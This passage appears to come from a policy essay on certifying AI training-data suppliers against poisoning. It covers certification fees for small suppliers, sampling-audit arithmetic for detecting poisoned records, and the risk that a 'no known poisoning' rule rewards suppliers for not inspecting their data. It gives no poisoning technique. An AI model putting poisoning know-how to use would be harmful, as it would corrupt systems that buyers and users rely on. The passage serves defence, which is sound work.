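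Small data suppliers could face the same problem as small developers, depending on the certificate. Fairly Trained charges a first-year total of $650 to a company with revenue under $100,000 and $6,500 to one with revenue over $10 million. These fees pay for a review of documents, and inspecting data costs more. Still, a sampling audit costs less when the file is smaller. In a file of 5,000 records, 250 poisoned ones would make up 5%, and an auditor with a perfect detector could rule out that many with a clean sample of 60. The costs of outside testers and poisoning exercises don't shrink with the file. A large buyer could pay for these itself and ask a small supplier only for a signed file and an honest description.

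Requiring data to have no "known" poisoning could also reward suppliers for not looking, because a supplier that inspected its file might find something suspicious and lose the sale. Buyers can avoid this by requiring suppliers to search the data and record the lists, filters, test results and sample size in the certificate, and by accepting a supplier that found poison, removed it and reported what it did.
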